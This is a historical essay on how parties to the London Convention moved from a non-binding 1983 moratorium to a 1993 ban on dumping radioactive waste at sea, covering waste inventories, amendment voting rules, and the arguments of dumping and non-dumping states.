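# From the 1983 moratorium to the 1993 ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea

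## Radioactive waste at sea and the 1972 treaty

Sea dumping of radioactive waste means deliberately disposing of it from ships, aircraft or platforms. The practice began in 1946, and fourteen states took part. It has been governed since 1975 by the London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea (called the London Dumping Convention until the early 1990s). In 1983 a majority of the treaty's parties voted for a non-binding moratorium. Ten years later the parties adopted a ban, which took effect on 20 February 1994. Much of the pressure to end dumping came from smaller countries that dumped nothing, and only a few states stood to lose a disposal route they were using. The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence because the developers of the most capable AI systems are based in a handful of states, and any limits that other states want would have to bind those few.

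### Waste, sites and states

Inventories of dumped waste record its activity, which is the number of atomic nuclei that decay each second. One decay per second is one becquerel. Because this unit is so small, the inventories use the terabecquerel (TBq), which is a million million becquerels, or about 27 curies in the older unit. Harm depends on the type of radiation and how much of it reaches people, so activity alone does not measure it. Activity falls over time as the atoms decay, and the totals below give the activity on the day of dumping.

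Most of the waste in the Atlantic was ordinary refuse from nuclear work, such as paper and textiles from decontamination, spent filters, and resins. Operators set it in concrete or bitumen inside metal drums and dropped them in deep water. They did not expect the drums to last. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s 2015 *Inventory of Radioactive Material Resulting from Historical Dumping, Accidents and Losses*, the package had to reach the seabed in one piece, after which the contents would disperse slowly into the surrounding water. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, made up about a third of the activity dumped in the North Atlantic. Alpha emitters made up less than 2%, nearly all of it plutonium and americium, some isotopes of which persist for thousands of years.

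The treaty treats high-level waste and all other radioactive waste differently, so a good deal hangs on where the line between them runs. The IAEA drew it provisionally in 1974 and revised it in 1978 and 1986. Under the 1986 definition, high-level waste includes used reactor fuel and the liquid left by the first stage of reprocessing that fuel, whether or not the operator has since solidified the liquid. It also includes any other material above certain concentrations:

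- 50 million becquerels per kilogram for alpha emitters;
- 20 billion becquerels per kilogram for beta and gamma emitters with half-lives above one year, tritium excepted;
- 3 million million becquerels per kilogram for tritium and for beta and gamma emitters with shorter half-lives.

Low-level waste here means everything below the threshold, including material that national regulators often class separately as intermediate-level.

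The United States made the first recorded disposal in 1946, some 80 kilometres off California, and by 1970 had put about 90,000 containers into the Pacific and the Atlantic. Britain followed in 1949, dumping nine tonnes in the north-east Atlantic. Early practice was fairly casual by later standards. Until 1963 Britain regularly used a site in the English Channel between 65 and 160 metres deep, and Belgium used the same site twice. In 1967 five European states (Belgium, Britain, France, West Germany and the Netherlands) dumped at one deep Atlantic location, and in 1969 seven dumped at or near another. West Germany dumped only once (480 barrels), as did Italy (100 drums). France stopped after two campaigns, and Sweden dumped in the Atlantic only once. From 1971 only Belgium, Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland continued dumping in the Atlantic.

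Three sets of IAEA figures give national totals. *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994), an article in the agency's bulletin, put the Atlantic total at 45,252 TBq, of which Britain had dumped 35,078 TBq. The IAEA's *Inventory of radioactive waste disposals at sea* (1999) revised these figures, and the 2015 inventory updated them again.

| State | Ocean | Years | Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994 (TBq) | IAEA, 1999 (TBq) | IAEA, 2015 (TBq) |
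|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Atlantic | 1948–1982 | 35,078 | 35,088 | 35,087 |
| Switzerland | Atlantic | 1969–1982 | 4,419 | 4,419 | 4,419 |
| United States | Atlantic, Pacific | 1946–1970 | 3,496 | 3,496 | 3,497 |
| Belgium | Atlantic | 1960–1982 | 2,120 | 2,120 | 2,120 |
| France | Atlantic (and Pacific, in the 2015 figures) | 1967–1969 (Atlantic) | 353 | 353 | 353 |
| Netherlands | Atlantic | 1967–1982 | 336 | 336 | 336 |
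| Japan | Pacific | 1955–1969 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Sweden | Atlantic, Baltic | 1959–1969 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New Zealand | Pacific | 1954–1976 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| West Germany | Atlantic | 1967 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Italy | Atlantic | 1969 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| South Korea | Pacific | 1968–1972 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Soviet Union | Arctic, Pacific | 1959–1991 | 90,859 | 39,243 | 38,885 |
| Russian Federation | Arctic, Pacific | 1992–1993 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
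| All states | | | 136,682 | 85,078 | about 84,720 |

The revisions hardly change the Atlantic figures. The British figure rose by about 10 TBq because Britain found records of old disposals in its coastal waters, including luminous watch dials and scrap radio valves. The Belgian and Swiss figures did not change. The large change is in the figure for the Soviet Union, which had dumped waste without telling the other parties, including reactors with their fuel still inside. Russia's first account put the activity of the reactors in the Kara Sea, in the Arctic, at 88,800 TBq. An international study organised by the IAEA then recalculated it at about 37,000 TBq. This correction accounts for nearly all of the fall in the world total between 1994 and 1999. The 1999 inventory is the better basis for comparison because its country table covers every type of waste and its annexes list each operation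 by year. The figures that follow come from it unless another source is named.

The information that governments had when they first voted in 1983 included none of the Soviet dumping. The IAEA's *Inventory of radioactive material entering the marine environment* (1991) still estimated the world total for 1946 to 1982 at 46,000 TBq, about half of the later figure. On the information available in 1983, sea dumping took place mainly in the north-east Atlantic, and Britain accounted for more than three quarters of the known radioactivity.

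Much less waste had been dumped in the Pacific, but states there still had reason to watch the issue. Finn (1983), a United States Senate staff member, reviewed nuclear activities in the region and found that likely sources of future releases included renewed sea dumping of low-level waste, reprocessing, and the possible storage of spent fuel on Pacific islands.

### The Atlantic site and the NEA scheme

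Until 1977 each government dumped on its own authority. In July of that year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly Western industrial countries, set up a Multilateral Consultation and Surveillance Mechanism for its members. The mechanism ran through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which kept the records of each operation. The NEA had already issued guidelines in 1974 on how to build the packages, and in 1979 it added a recommended procedure for the work at sea.

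Surveys of the dump sites also began in 1977. By 1980 all four remaining states were dumping their waste at the same site, at 46° north and 16°45' west, where the water is up to 4,750 metres deep. Measured on a map, the site is close to 700 kilometres north-west of the Spanish coast. From 1980 a standing research programme reviewed whether it remained suitable.

The scheme was consultative, as its name suggests. National authorities still approved the operations, and the participating states discussed a practice that some of them relied on. The scheme replaced many dumping sites with one deep site and introduced common standards for the drums, but it did not reduce the amounts dumped. The radioactivity dumped in the north-east Atlantic peaked in 1980 at almost 7,000 TBq.

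In 1982, the last year of dumping there, the four states disposed of about 4,750 TBq. Britain accounted for 3,803 TBq, Switzerland for 647, Belgium for 246 and the Netherlands for 55. Belgium sent the most by weight, with 5,100 tonnes of packages, followed by the Netherlands with 3,049, Britain with 2,697 and Switzerland with 847. Closing the route would therefore leave Britain with by far the most radioactivity to place elsewhere, and Belgium with the most waste by weight.

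### Two annexes and a permit

The London Convention came out of the United Nations conference on the human environment at Stockholm in 1972. States signed it that December, and it entered into force on 30 August 1975. In Article I of the *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, the parties pledge to take "all practicable steps" against pollution by dumping of matter "liable to create hazards to human health" or to harm marine life. They later argued at length over how much evidence was needed to show that matter was "liable" to cause such harm.

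The treaty covers only dumping, not liquid waste piped into the sea from coastal plants. According to the 2015 inventory, reprocessing plants discharged close to 400,000 TBq into northern European waters up to 2000, more than four times the activity that all states combined ever dumped.

The treaty regulates dumping through two lists. Annex I, the "black list", names what no party may dump, except in trace quantities. The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1976), East Germany's law gazette, printed the original version of the annex in English. That version covers mercury, cadmium, persistent plastics, oil and certain chlorine and similar compounds. Its sixth paragraph adds high-level radioactive waste, "defined on public health, biological or other grounds" by the competent international body, which was the IAEA. The words "or other grounds" leave the IAEA more latitude than a strictly medical test would.

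Annex II, the "grey list", named substances that a party could dump with special care, including radioactive waste not classed as high-level. The British minister Eldon Griffiths told Parliament that the treaty prohibited the dumping of high-level waste "except in serious emergencies" and required a special permit for other radioactive waste (Hansard, 1972).

A government that wanted to dump drums of radioactive waste first had to compare the waste with the IAEA's definition of high-level waste. If the waste was high-level, it could not be dumped. If it was not, the government's own authorities could issue a special permit, but they had to consider the IAEA's advice on choosing a site and assessing the effects on the environment. The IAEA also advised governments to keep records of the operation and to notify the treaty's secretariat, the International Maritime Organization in London, in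 advance.

The IAEA's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1975), a circular to governments, describes this advice as recommendations that parties "should take fully into account" when they issue permits, so it was not formally binding. The agency could prohibit the dumping of a waste by defining it as high-level, but a state that wanted to dump any other radioactive waste decided for itself whether to issue the permit. Other parties could not veto a permit. To stop the dumping of low-level waste by law, they had to move that waste from Annex II to Annex I.

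Meanwhile, regional treaties for the Baltic in 1974 and the Mediterranean in 1976 prohibited all radioactive dumping in those seas, but neither covered the open Atlantic.

### How the parties change an annex

The parties meet regularly at Consultative Meetings, where they can adopt a resolution asking governments to refrain from something without changing their legal duties, as they did with the moratorium. To change those duties, the parties have to amend the treaty. Article XV sets out two amendment procedures with quite different effects.

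An amendment to the treaty's articles binds only states that formally accept it, whereas an amendment to the annexes also binds states that do nothing. The wording of the annex rule, again as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, contains three conditions that became important.

The first condition is that amendments to the annexes "will be based on scientific or technical considerations". Article XV does not specify how strong those considerations must be, who judges them, or whether political and social reasons may also count. The parties did take the requirement seriously. When the Fifth Consultative Meeting amended both annexes in September 1980, the preamble to its resolution, in the United Nations treaty record, repeated the requirement and referred to the scientific background material before the meeting. Whether a ban on dumping low-level waste could meet the condition was one of the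 main disputes of the following decade.

An annex amendment then needs "a two-thirds majority of those present" to pass. Absent parties do not count, but read literally, the phrase includes parties that attend and abstain, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If thirty parties attend, twenty must vote in favour, so a vote of fifteen to five with ten abstentions would fail.

Once the meeting has approved an amendment, it takes effect immediately for any party that notifies its acceptance. After 100 days it takes effect for all the others, except those that have declared within that time that they are "not able to accept" it. A party that objects in this way keeps its previous rights and duties on that point and remains in the treaty for everything else.

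The parties had already used the procedure to amend the annexes before anyone applied it to radioactive waste. In October 1978 they adopted amendments on the burning of waste at sea and agreed to treat 1 December as the date of adoption. According to the United Nations record, the amendments took effect on 11 March 1979, 100 days after that date, for every state then party to the treaty except West Germany and New Zealand.

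These rules favour the side with more governments present, up to a point. Each party has one vote, regardless of what it dumps. In 1988 an intergovernmental panel of experts reported on the parties' answers to a questionnaire about radioactive waste. According to the panel's summary, reprinted in the IAEA's 1999 inventory, only ten of 26 parties stated that they had ever dumped such waste, and most of those had stopped long before. The Soviet Union answered that it had not. Four of the 26 were still dumping in 1982. At a meeting of 26 parties, an amendment would need 18 votes, so nine parties could block it by voting against or abstaining. The four would have needed the support of five governments that were not dumping waste themselves.

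A two-thirds majority could outlaw the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, but any country that lodged an objection within 100 days could lawfully continue. Britain alone accounted for four fifths of the radioactivity dumped in the north-east Atlantic in 1982. If Britain objected, the ban would not have applied to most of the radioactivity being dumped there.

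## The votes of 1983, 1985 and 1993

### February 1983: two bans proposed, a suspension adopted

States opposed to radioactive dumping first sought a binding ban. Before the Seventh Consultative Meeting in February 1983, the Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru submitted a joint draft amendment to the annexes that would have banned all radioactive dumping immediately. The Nordic states proposed a ban from 1990, which would have given the states still dumping about seven years to find another way to dispose of their waste.

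Britain had decided its position on the Pacific draft before the delegations met. According to Hansard (1983), the minister Alick Buchanan-Smith told Parliament on 26 January that amendments had to rest on "sound scientific or technical considerations", and that nobody had demonstrated such a case. The word "sound" was his addition to the wording of Article XV. On the British reading, a proposal based on scientific material could still fail the test if the science was weak.

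A plan for independent scientists to review the evidence and report to a later meeting replaced both proposals. Britain wanted this review, and in July 1983 its government told Parliament that it had taken "the initiative in obtaining a further scrutiny of the scientific evidence" (Hansard, 1983).

That left open what the practising states would do while the scientists worked. If the meeting agreed on a review and nothing else, dumping could go on as before. Spain, the nearest coastal state to the Atlantic site, proposed that all dumping stop until the experts had reported, and it forced a roll call, so each government had to put its position on the record. The motion passed by 19 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions, and became resolution LDC.14(7). (The number in brackets is that of the Consultative Meeting, here the seventh.)

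By then both sides had accepted that the evidence needed to be reviewed, and they were voting on whether dumping should continue in the meantime. Britain had asked for the review but lost control of it over this question.

When a member of Parliament asked in April about the "moratorium", Buchanan-Smith replied for the British government that "no such moratorium is in force". He said that the meeting had called for a voluntary suspension, and that the treaty and its annexes still provided for the dumping of low-level waste (Hansard, 1983). In July the government added that the resolution had no scientific basis. Buchanan-Smith was right about the law, because the resolution did not change Annex II. A British special permit for low-level waste would still have been valid in the summer of 1983.

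### September 1985: the suspension becomes open-ended

The 1983 suspension was to last until the parties received the experts' final report, which went to the Ninth Consultative Meeting in September 1985. Supporters of the request to stop dumping then needed a new resolution to keep it from lapsing.

Spain again led them, this time with a draft sponsored by sixteen parties. The United States offered a separate draft. The meeting defeated amendments from Canada, the United States and West Germany, then adopted resolution LDC.21(9) by 25 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The sixteen sponsors alone outnumbered the opponents and abstainers combined, so the other side would have found it hard to win without drawing some sponsors away.

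West Germany and Canada both lost their amendments. West Germany voted for the resolution anyway, but Canada, which had supported the suspension in 1983, voted against it.

The adopted text, in IMO's *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea* (1985), again suspends all dumping of radioactive waste, but it replaces the single report of 1983 with a programme of work. The suspension continues until the completion of the studies and assessments listed in four paragraphs of the resolution:

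- a study by a panel of experts of the wider political, legal, economic and social aspects of sea dumping, to complement the scientific report already before the meeting;
- a comparison with disposal on land, including the costs and risks of the land-based options;
- an examination of whether anyone can prove that dumping will not harm human life or cause significant damage to the marine environment;
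- advice from the IAEA on several technical points.

The IAEA had three tasks under the last item. It was to determine whether any newly identified risks justified reconsidering which radioactive materials were unfit for dumping, and to set upper limits on the radiation dose that dumping under the treaty might cause. It was also to set a numerical level of radioactivity below which the treaty's rules on radioactive waste would not apply. This third task became important later because sewage sludge, harbour mud and almost anything else that ships dump at sea contain some radioactivity, so any ban on all radioactive waste would need a lower limit.

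In the resolution, the parties also asked for an inventory of radioactive waste entering the sea from all sources and for procedures to establish who would be liable for damage from dumping. Neither request affects how long the suspension lasts.

The 1983 suspension depended on one report with an expected delivery date. After 1985 it depended on the several studies on this list, which ranged from international law to the economics of disposal on land and had no deadlines. The request to refrain from dumping stood as long as any of them was unfinished. Delay therefore helped the opponents of dumping, and a government that wanted to resume had an interest in quick answers.

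The suspension's stated purpose was to allow time for a "broader basis for an informed judgement" on proposals to amend the annexes. Its sponsors did not present it as a substitute for a binding ban. In the preamble the parties also accepted, citing the experts, that social factors might in the end outweigh purely scientific and technical ones. They could easily base a resolution on social factors, but an annex amendment would still have to meet the condition in Article XV.

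The preamble also records that the few states that dumped waste had halted the practice since February 1983. The majority could therefore ask them to continue the halt, an easier request than Spain's two years before.

### From the suspension to a ban, 1986–1993

The Tenth Consultative Meeting followed up the first request with resolution LDC.28(10), the basis for an intergovernmental panel known as IGPRAD. According to Hansard's *London Dumping Convention*, the parties agreed in October 1988 that the panel should continue its studies at meetings in 1989 and 1990. The panel had still not finished by the Fifteenth Consultative Meeting in November 1992.

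Opponents of dumping worried as the panel neared the end of its work. The International Collective in Support of Fishworkers expected the panel to finish by the end of 1993 and warned in *Prevention or regulation* that dumping could resume once it reported, unless the parties took a new decision first. The organisation saw Japan, Taiwan, France, Britain and the United States as interested in future dumping. Its reading of the 1985 resolution was sound, since the resolution suspended dumping only "pending the completion" of studies and did not provide for an extension. The parties could adopt a third resolution, amend the annexes or let the suspension lapse.

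In 1992 a group of parties led by Denmark proposed the second course, with amendments that would turn the suspension into a ban. The timing helped them, because in June of that year governments at the United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro had adopted a programme called Agenda 21. It encouraged the parties to speed up their studies on replacing the voluntary moratorium with a ban. Agenda 21 did not bind them to adopt one, but governments were now specifically calling for a ban to be studied, whereas in 1985 the parties had spoken of further consideration before an informed judgement.

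Amending the London Dumping Convention normally took two meetings. Under a procedure dating from the Fifth Consultative Meeting in 1980, one meeting approved an amendment in principle and designated a later one to consider it again. A resolution of the parties on an unrelated change to Annex II describes this procedure. The Danish-led proposals of 1992 and the decision a year later fit the same pattern.

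The Sixteenth Consultative Meeting took place from 8 to 12 November 1993, a few weeks after Russia had dumped liquid radioactive waste in the Pacific. IGPRAD had by then delivered its final report. Britain tried to keep open an option to dump in future, but the other parties did not agree. The meeting adopted the ban, resolution LC.51(16), by 37 votes to none. Belgium, Britain, China, France and Russia abstained.

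In the preamble to that resolution, the London Convention parties cited the provision in Agenda 21, the conclusions and options in IGPRAD's report, and a resolution on the precautionary approach from their fourteenth meeting. The panel had set out several options for governments and left the choice to the meeting.

The ban was one of four resolutions adopted at the meeting, according to Hansard (1993). The others covered the dumping of industrial waste, the burning of waste at sea and a review of the rest of the treaty. The minister Michael Jack told Parliament on 25 November that Britain had fully supported those three. It had abstained on radioactive waste and was "currently considering the implications".

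The vote on 12 November 1993 established the ban, but each of the five countries that abstained could exempt itself by objecting within 100 days, by 20 February 1994. Any that did not object would be bound by the ban in the same way as the 37 that had voted in favour.

### What the amendment changed

Before 1993, the sixth paragraph of Annex I covered only high-level radioactive waste. The amendment extended it to radioactive waste and other radioactive matter in general, so what a government could license no longer depended on the IAEA's threshold. National authorities could no longer issue a permit for a drum of contaminated laboratory filters, just as they could not for used reactor fuel.

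The parties attached an exemption and a review to the new rule.

The exemption covers material such as sewage sludge and dredged mud that contains only trace amounts of radioactivity, though the treaty's other rules still apply to it. The amendment sets no figure for "trace". The IAEA defines the level, which is essentially the third task the parties had given it in 1985, and the parties then have to adopt it. Without the exemption, a port authority dredging a harbour could have breached the ban by moving mud that contained only natural radioactivity.

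The review is a scientific study of all radioactive waste except high-level waste. The parties had to complete the first one within 25 years of the ban's entry into force, by February 2019, and must repeat it every 25 years. In each review they reconsider whether this waste should stay in Annex I, and they may take factors other than science into account.

Like the 1985 resolution, the 1993 amendment ties a restriction on dumping to a scientific study. The 1985 restriction ended when the studies did, but the 1993 restriction stays in place whatever the study finds, until the parties amend Annex I again by the same procedure, which takes two thirds of those present. At a meeting of 42 parties, opponents of dumping had needed 28 votes to impose the ban. Once it was in force, lifting it at a meeting of the same size would also take 28 votes, so 15 parties could keep it in place by voting against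 or abstaining.

This also shows how little Britain obtained. An option to dump in future would have let it eventually resume by its own decision. The review lets every party argue for a change at regular intervals, but a party still bound by the ban may not dump until two thirds of the others present agree.

### How governments moved

The totals conceal a good deal of movement between the sides. The table shows the governments whose changes of position are most instructive.

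| State | February 1983 | September 1985 | November 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | For | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Netherlands | Against | For | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| West Germany (Germany from 1990) | Abstained | For | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Japan | Against | Abstained | For |
| United States | Against | Against | For |
| France | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
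| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Abstained |

Nobody voted against the ban in 1993 and only five states abstained, so Canada, the Netherlands and Germany supported it if they voted.

Six governments voted against in 1983 and six in 1985, but the Netherlands and Japan had left the opposing side by the second vote, and Canada and France had joined it. Whether a state was dumping does not fully explain these changes. The Netherlands was one of the four states still using the Atlantic site in 1982, yet it joined the majority within three years. Canada, which does not appear in the IAEA's national totals for dumped waste, moved to the opposing side.

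The majority grew more because additional governments voted than because governments changed their votes. If every 1983 supporter except Canada voted the same way again, they supplied 18 of the 25 votes, and the Netherlands and West Germany brought the total to 20. At least five votes must therefore have come from other governments that abstained in 1983 or had no recorded vote that year. Recorded votes rose from 30 to 38, and the additional governments largely supported the suspension or abstained.

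None of the earlier opponents voted against the ban in 1993. The United States and Japan, which had voted against the moratorium in 1983, voted for the ban, in large part because of events outside the meeting. Britain and Belgium, two of the four states that had dumped waste in the Atlantic in 1982, still would not vote for it.

### Would the early votes have passed an amendment?

The resolutions of 1983 and 1985 needed only a majority. An annex amendment needed two thirds of those present, including abstainers. Applying this two-thirds test to all three votes gives the following result.

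| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Total recorded | Share in favour | Votes needed for two thirds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 19 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 63.3% | 20 | −1 |
| 1985 | 25 | 6 | 7 | 38 | 65.8% | 26 | −1 |
| 1993 | 37 | 0 | 5 | 42 | 88.1% | 28 | +9 |

In both 1983 and 1985, the majority was one vote short of two thirds. If West Germany had voted in 1983 as it did in 1985, the majority would have had 20 of 30, exactly two thirds. If Canada had voted in 1985 as it did in 1983, the majority would have had 26 of 38, just over two thirds.

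The treaty's unusual way of counting abstentions determines whether the suspension reached two thirds. Many bodies count only votes for and against. By that method, the suspension had 76% support in 1983 and 81% in 1985, above two thirds both times. The five governments that abstained in 1983 may have meant to stay neutral, but on an amendment their abstentions would have helped to block it.

The threshold under Article XV depends on the number of parties present, which may have been higher than the number of recorded votes, but not lower, because a delegation can attend a meeting without voting. For the 1983 and 1985 votes, higher attendance could only have widened the shortfall or left it unchanged. One additional party in 1983 would have raised the threshold to 21 and left the majority two votes short. In 1985, one additional party would have left the threshold at 26, and a second would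 have raised it to 27. Both majorities therefore fell short at any possible attendance.

For 1993 the correction works in the other direction, but it doesn't change the outcome. Thirty-seven votes are two thirds of any meeting of up to 55 parties, so the ban would still have passed if 13 more delegations had attended without voting. SAMUDRA (1993), the fishworkers' journal, put the treaty's full membership at 69 states at the time of the 1992 meeting. Two thirds of 69 is 46, so the ban would have failed if the rule had counted all parties instead of only those present.

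The coalition may have chosen a non-binding resolution in 1983 because it knew it lacked the votes for a binding prohibition. The vote count is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. Kiribati, Nauru and the Nordic states had first asked for prohibitions, and they gave way before the roll call showed how many votes there were. Nor could anyone have confidently predicted a shortfall of one vote.

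An actual amendment would probably have lost a few of the 19 votes and so fallen short by more than one. Governments in 1983 were voting on a pause until scientists had reported, which commits a country to much less than a permanent ban does. Canada supported that pause but opposed an open-ended one two years later, so at least one of the 19 votes was conditional.

Even with a secure two-thirds majority, the sponsors would have had three other reasons to prefer a resolution to an amendment. The first was speed, because a resolution requesting a suspension of dumping could apply to the coming summer. Under the two-meeting procedure in place since 1980, the February meeting would normally have approved an amendment only in principle. After a later meeting adopted it, another 100 days would have passed before it bound any party that had not accepted it.

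The scientific condition was another obstacle. Britain had announced in January that the Pacific proposal did not meet it, and the meeting had just agreed to ask experts for a review. To adopt an amendment before the experts reported, the majority would have had to argue that the science was already sufficient. Spain's motion was based on the fact that there would be a review, so a government could vote for it without making that argument or taking a view on whether dumping was harmful.

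The right to object seems the weightiest of the three, because more votes could not have removed it. Britain could have objected to an amendment and lawfully carried on dumping. It was also free to ignore the resolution, as its ministers pointed out, but it would have been going against a recorded majority that had asked every party to stop, without the legal exemption that a declared objection would have given it.

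## What the opposing groups of states argued

Governments could vote for the pause in Spain's 1983 motion without giving their reasons, which differed considerably. Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to keep sea dumping available. Kiribati, Nauru, Spain, the Nordic states, Ireland and the Philippines wanted it to end. Canada sought a middle position, and the Netherlands, West Germany, Portugal and Argentina shared parts of its view. A state's position did not always match its dumping record. Sweden had dumped waste in both the Atlantic and the Baltic but now wanted a ban, while the United States still defended the practice even though it had dumped nothing since 1970.

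### Keeping the option open

Britain, which had been dumping waste in the north-east Atlantic since 1949, argued that nobody had shown any harm. Its opponents could not name anyone the waste had injured. In an answer to Parliament in January 1983, recorded in Hansard, Buchanan-Smith treated this lack of evidence as reason enough to reject the draft amendment from Kiribati and Nauru.

Supporters of dumping also argued that hospitals, laboratories and power stations would keep producing radioactive waste under a ban, and that this waste would still need disposal. On land, it might expose the workers who guard it or leak into groundwater that people drink, whereas nobody lives at the bottom of the Atlantic or takes drinking water from it. They concluded that governments should compare the sea with the best available site on land, because looking only at the risk in the sea could lead them to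 choose the more dangerous option.

This view had official backing in the United States. In 1981 a federal advisory committee, writing about non-radioactive waste, urged the government to dispose of waste wherever it would do the least harm, instead of protecting land, sea, fresh water and air under unrelated laws. It later applied the same reasoning to radioactive waste. The committee recommended revising the policy that ruled out the ocean for low-level waste, but did not ask the government to give up its preference for land disposal.

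It is reasonable to ask whether disposal at sea is safer than disposal on land, but the answer could favour either. In 1983 the parties had no agreed comparison of the two, and they asked for one only in 1985. Until then, the states that dumped waste at sea could fairly say that nobody had shown land disposal to be safer, and their opponents could say the same about sea disposal.

Some governments had the practical problem of finding somewhere to bury waste on land. Belgium and the Netherlands are small and densely populated, and much of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Japan is also crowded, and it has earthquakes and volcanoes. Switzerland is mountainous and has no coast, so it depended on its neighbours' ports even to dump at sea. For these countries, a shared deep-water site with common packaging standards and an international body keeping the records could seem more responsible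 than four or five separate burial grounds in poor locations. A large country with empty, dry land gives up little by voting to end sea dumping, and the burden falls mostly on countries without such land.

The shortage of land sites was partly political, though. Residents near a proposed site could protest, go to court and vote, and in several countries they did so effectively. Foreign fishermen had no vote, so a government could find the sea attractive because nobody there could refuse, even where its engineers would have accepted a site on land. The argument about crowded countries is weakest here against the other side's argument about consent.

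Finally, the defenders of dumping wanted changes to the treaty's lists to rest on science, as governments had understood they would when they joined. They worried that if a majority could move a substance to Annex I because the public disliked it, the parties might prohibit other uses of the sea in the same way. Britain also disposed of sewage sludge at sea, so it had an interest in how the parties chose what to prohibit. The worry was reasonable, since parties that ignore the evidence when they vote could just as easily permit dangerous substances as prohibit harmless ones.

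The states in this group had different amounts at stake. Britain, Belgium and Switzerland used the Atlantic site up to 1982. France had stopped in 1969 and was mainly defending its right to dump. The United States was considering future dumping. Branch, who surveyed nuclear dumping and storage in the Pacific, reported that the US Navy planned to sink at least 100 obsolete nuclear submarines there over three decades. Japan had the most developed plan of any state that was not already dumping.

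### Japan's plan for the Pacific

Japanese officials had discussed dumping low-level waste in the deep Pacific since the mid-1970s. Japan had last dumped waste in 1969, off its own coast, and officials put the number of drums at 1,661. They now proposed to dump waste from the country's nuclear industry, which by then had about 25 reactors, at a site far out to sea and more than 6,000 metres deep.

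Finn describes a trial followed by full operation. The trial would put 5,000 to 10,000 containers on the seabed, holding a total of about 500 curies (18.5 TBq). Full operation could then dispose of up to a million drums over a decade, putting about 100,000 curies (3,700 TBq) into the sea each year. The trial would have exceeded the 15 TBq that Japan had ever dumped, and a year of full operation would have come close to the 3,803 TBq that Britain dumped in 1982.

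These figures imply an average of 0.05 to 0.1 curies in each trial container. At 100,000 drums a year, full operation would have averaged about one curie per drum, ten to twenty times as much. The trial could therefore have shown little about the effect of releases on the scale that the islanders feared, though it could have shown whether containers reached the bottom intact and whether the ships could find the right spot.

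The sources disagree about how far the site was from Tokyo. Finn puts it about 900 nautical miles (nearly 1,700 kilometres) south-east of the city and somewhat nearer to the Northern Marianas. Japan's science minister gave the distance from Tokyo as 900 kilometres. Both figures are 900, so somebody probably confused the units. Other descriptions place the site roughly halfway between Tokyo and the Northern Marianas.

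In August 1980 the Japanese government sent four officials to Guam and six South Pacific nations to explain its plan to start dumping radioactive waste at sea the following year. One of them, Minoru Honami of the Science and Technology Agency, presented the first dumping as an experiment to confirm that the operation was safe, according to *Japan promotes N-dump plan*, a report by the New Zealand news agency NZPA. NZPA's *N-waste plan condemned* cites a deputy director of Honami's agency, a Mr Goto, as saying that Australia and New Zealand had shown understanding for the plan and that Japan now had to seek the same from the other Pacific nations. Australian campaigners against uranium mining condemned the plan at once.

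On 14 November 1980 the London Convention took effect for Japan. The government was also putting in place its domestic rules for sea dumping, after which it only had to notify the NEA a year before the first operation. Officials said that these rules were part of joining the treaty and did not mean that dumping was about to begin. Opponents in the islands concluded that it was. Both readings were plausible, because joining the treaty meant accepting international supervision but also completed the legal groundwork for a permit.

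Japan's science minister, Ichiro Nakagawa, went to Wellington in August 1981 to reassure New Zealand. PA's *Nuclear undertaking* reports that he promised Japan would not throw its rubbish into somebody else's garden, would not dump without consulting Pacific countries, and would follow the OECD's conditions for any dumping. He added that the waste was safe enough to go into the middle of Tokyo Bay, and that only the international conditions required dumping it elsewhere.

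David Lange of New Zealand's opposition Labour Party called the remark flippant. He said governments that produce nuclear waste are responsible for handling it safely, according to the newspaper report *Nuclear waste safety disputed*. He expected Japan's nuclear programme to grow and wanted "vigorous and united opposition" to using the Pacific as a convenient place for its waste. He also feared that spillage or a build-up of radiation could ruin the area for people and marine life, and prevent later exploration of its other resources.

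Lange overstated the law when he said that dumping at the site was contrary to the London Convention because the site lay in a big fishing area. The treaty requires a government to consider the effects on fisheries before it issues a permit, but it does not prohibit dumping in fishing areas. Japan could lawfully have gone ahead if it had considered those effects and found them acceptable.

Nakagawa's argument was stronger than his critics allowed. International guidance required a deep and remote site whatever the waste contained, so choosing one did not prove that Japan thought the waste dangerous. But international bodies preferred such sites because distance reduces the chance that people will be exposed. He could not consistently rely on the site's depth and remoteness as a safeguard and also suggest that it made no difference where the drums went.

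His promise to consult did not give the islanders a say in the decision either. In October 1981 the South Pacific Conference, a regional meeting of the islands' governments, met at Vila in Vanuatu and resolved that governments should drop all plans for nuclear tests or waste dumping in the region. Japan had asked for the region's view, but its ambassador to Fiji then told the delegates that the dumping would go ahead once the experimental programme was finished, according to The Press' *N-dump at sea?* (1981).

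Japan dumped no waste in 1981 or in the years that followed. The government repeatedly postponed the plan as protests continued, and Japan voted against the suspension in February 1983. In early 1985 Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone told Pacific islanders that the proposal was no longer under active consideration, but he did not renounce it. Observers still expected the nuclear industry to press for disposal at sea if it kept growing. In September 1985 Japan abstained on the second resolution.

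The protests delayed the plan well before the parties voted on anything, so the moratorium was not solely responsible for stopping it. Japan was also unusually open to such pressure because it had no dumping operation to keep running and was seeking the goodwill of island governments that it also relied on for access to fishing grounds.

### Ending dumping for good

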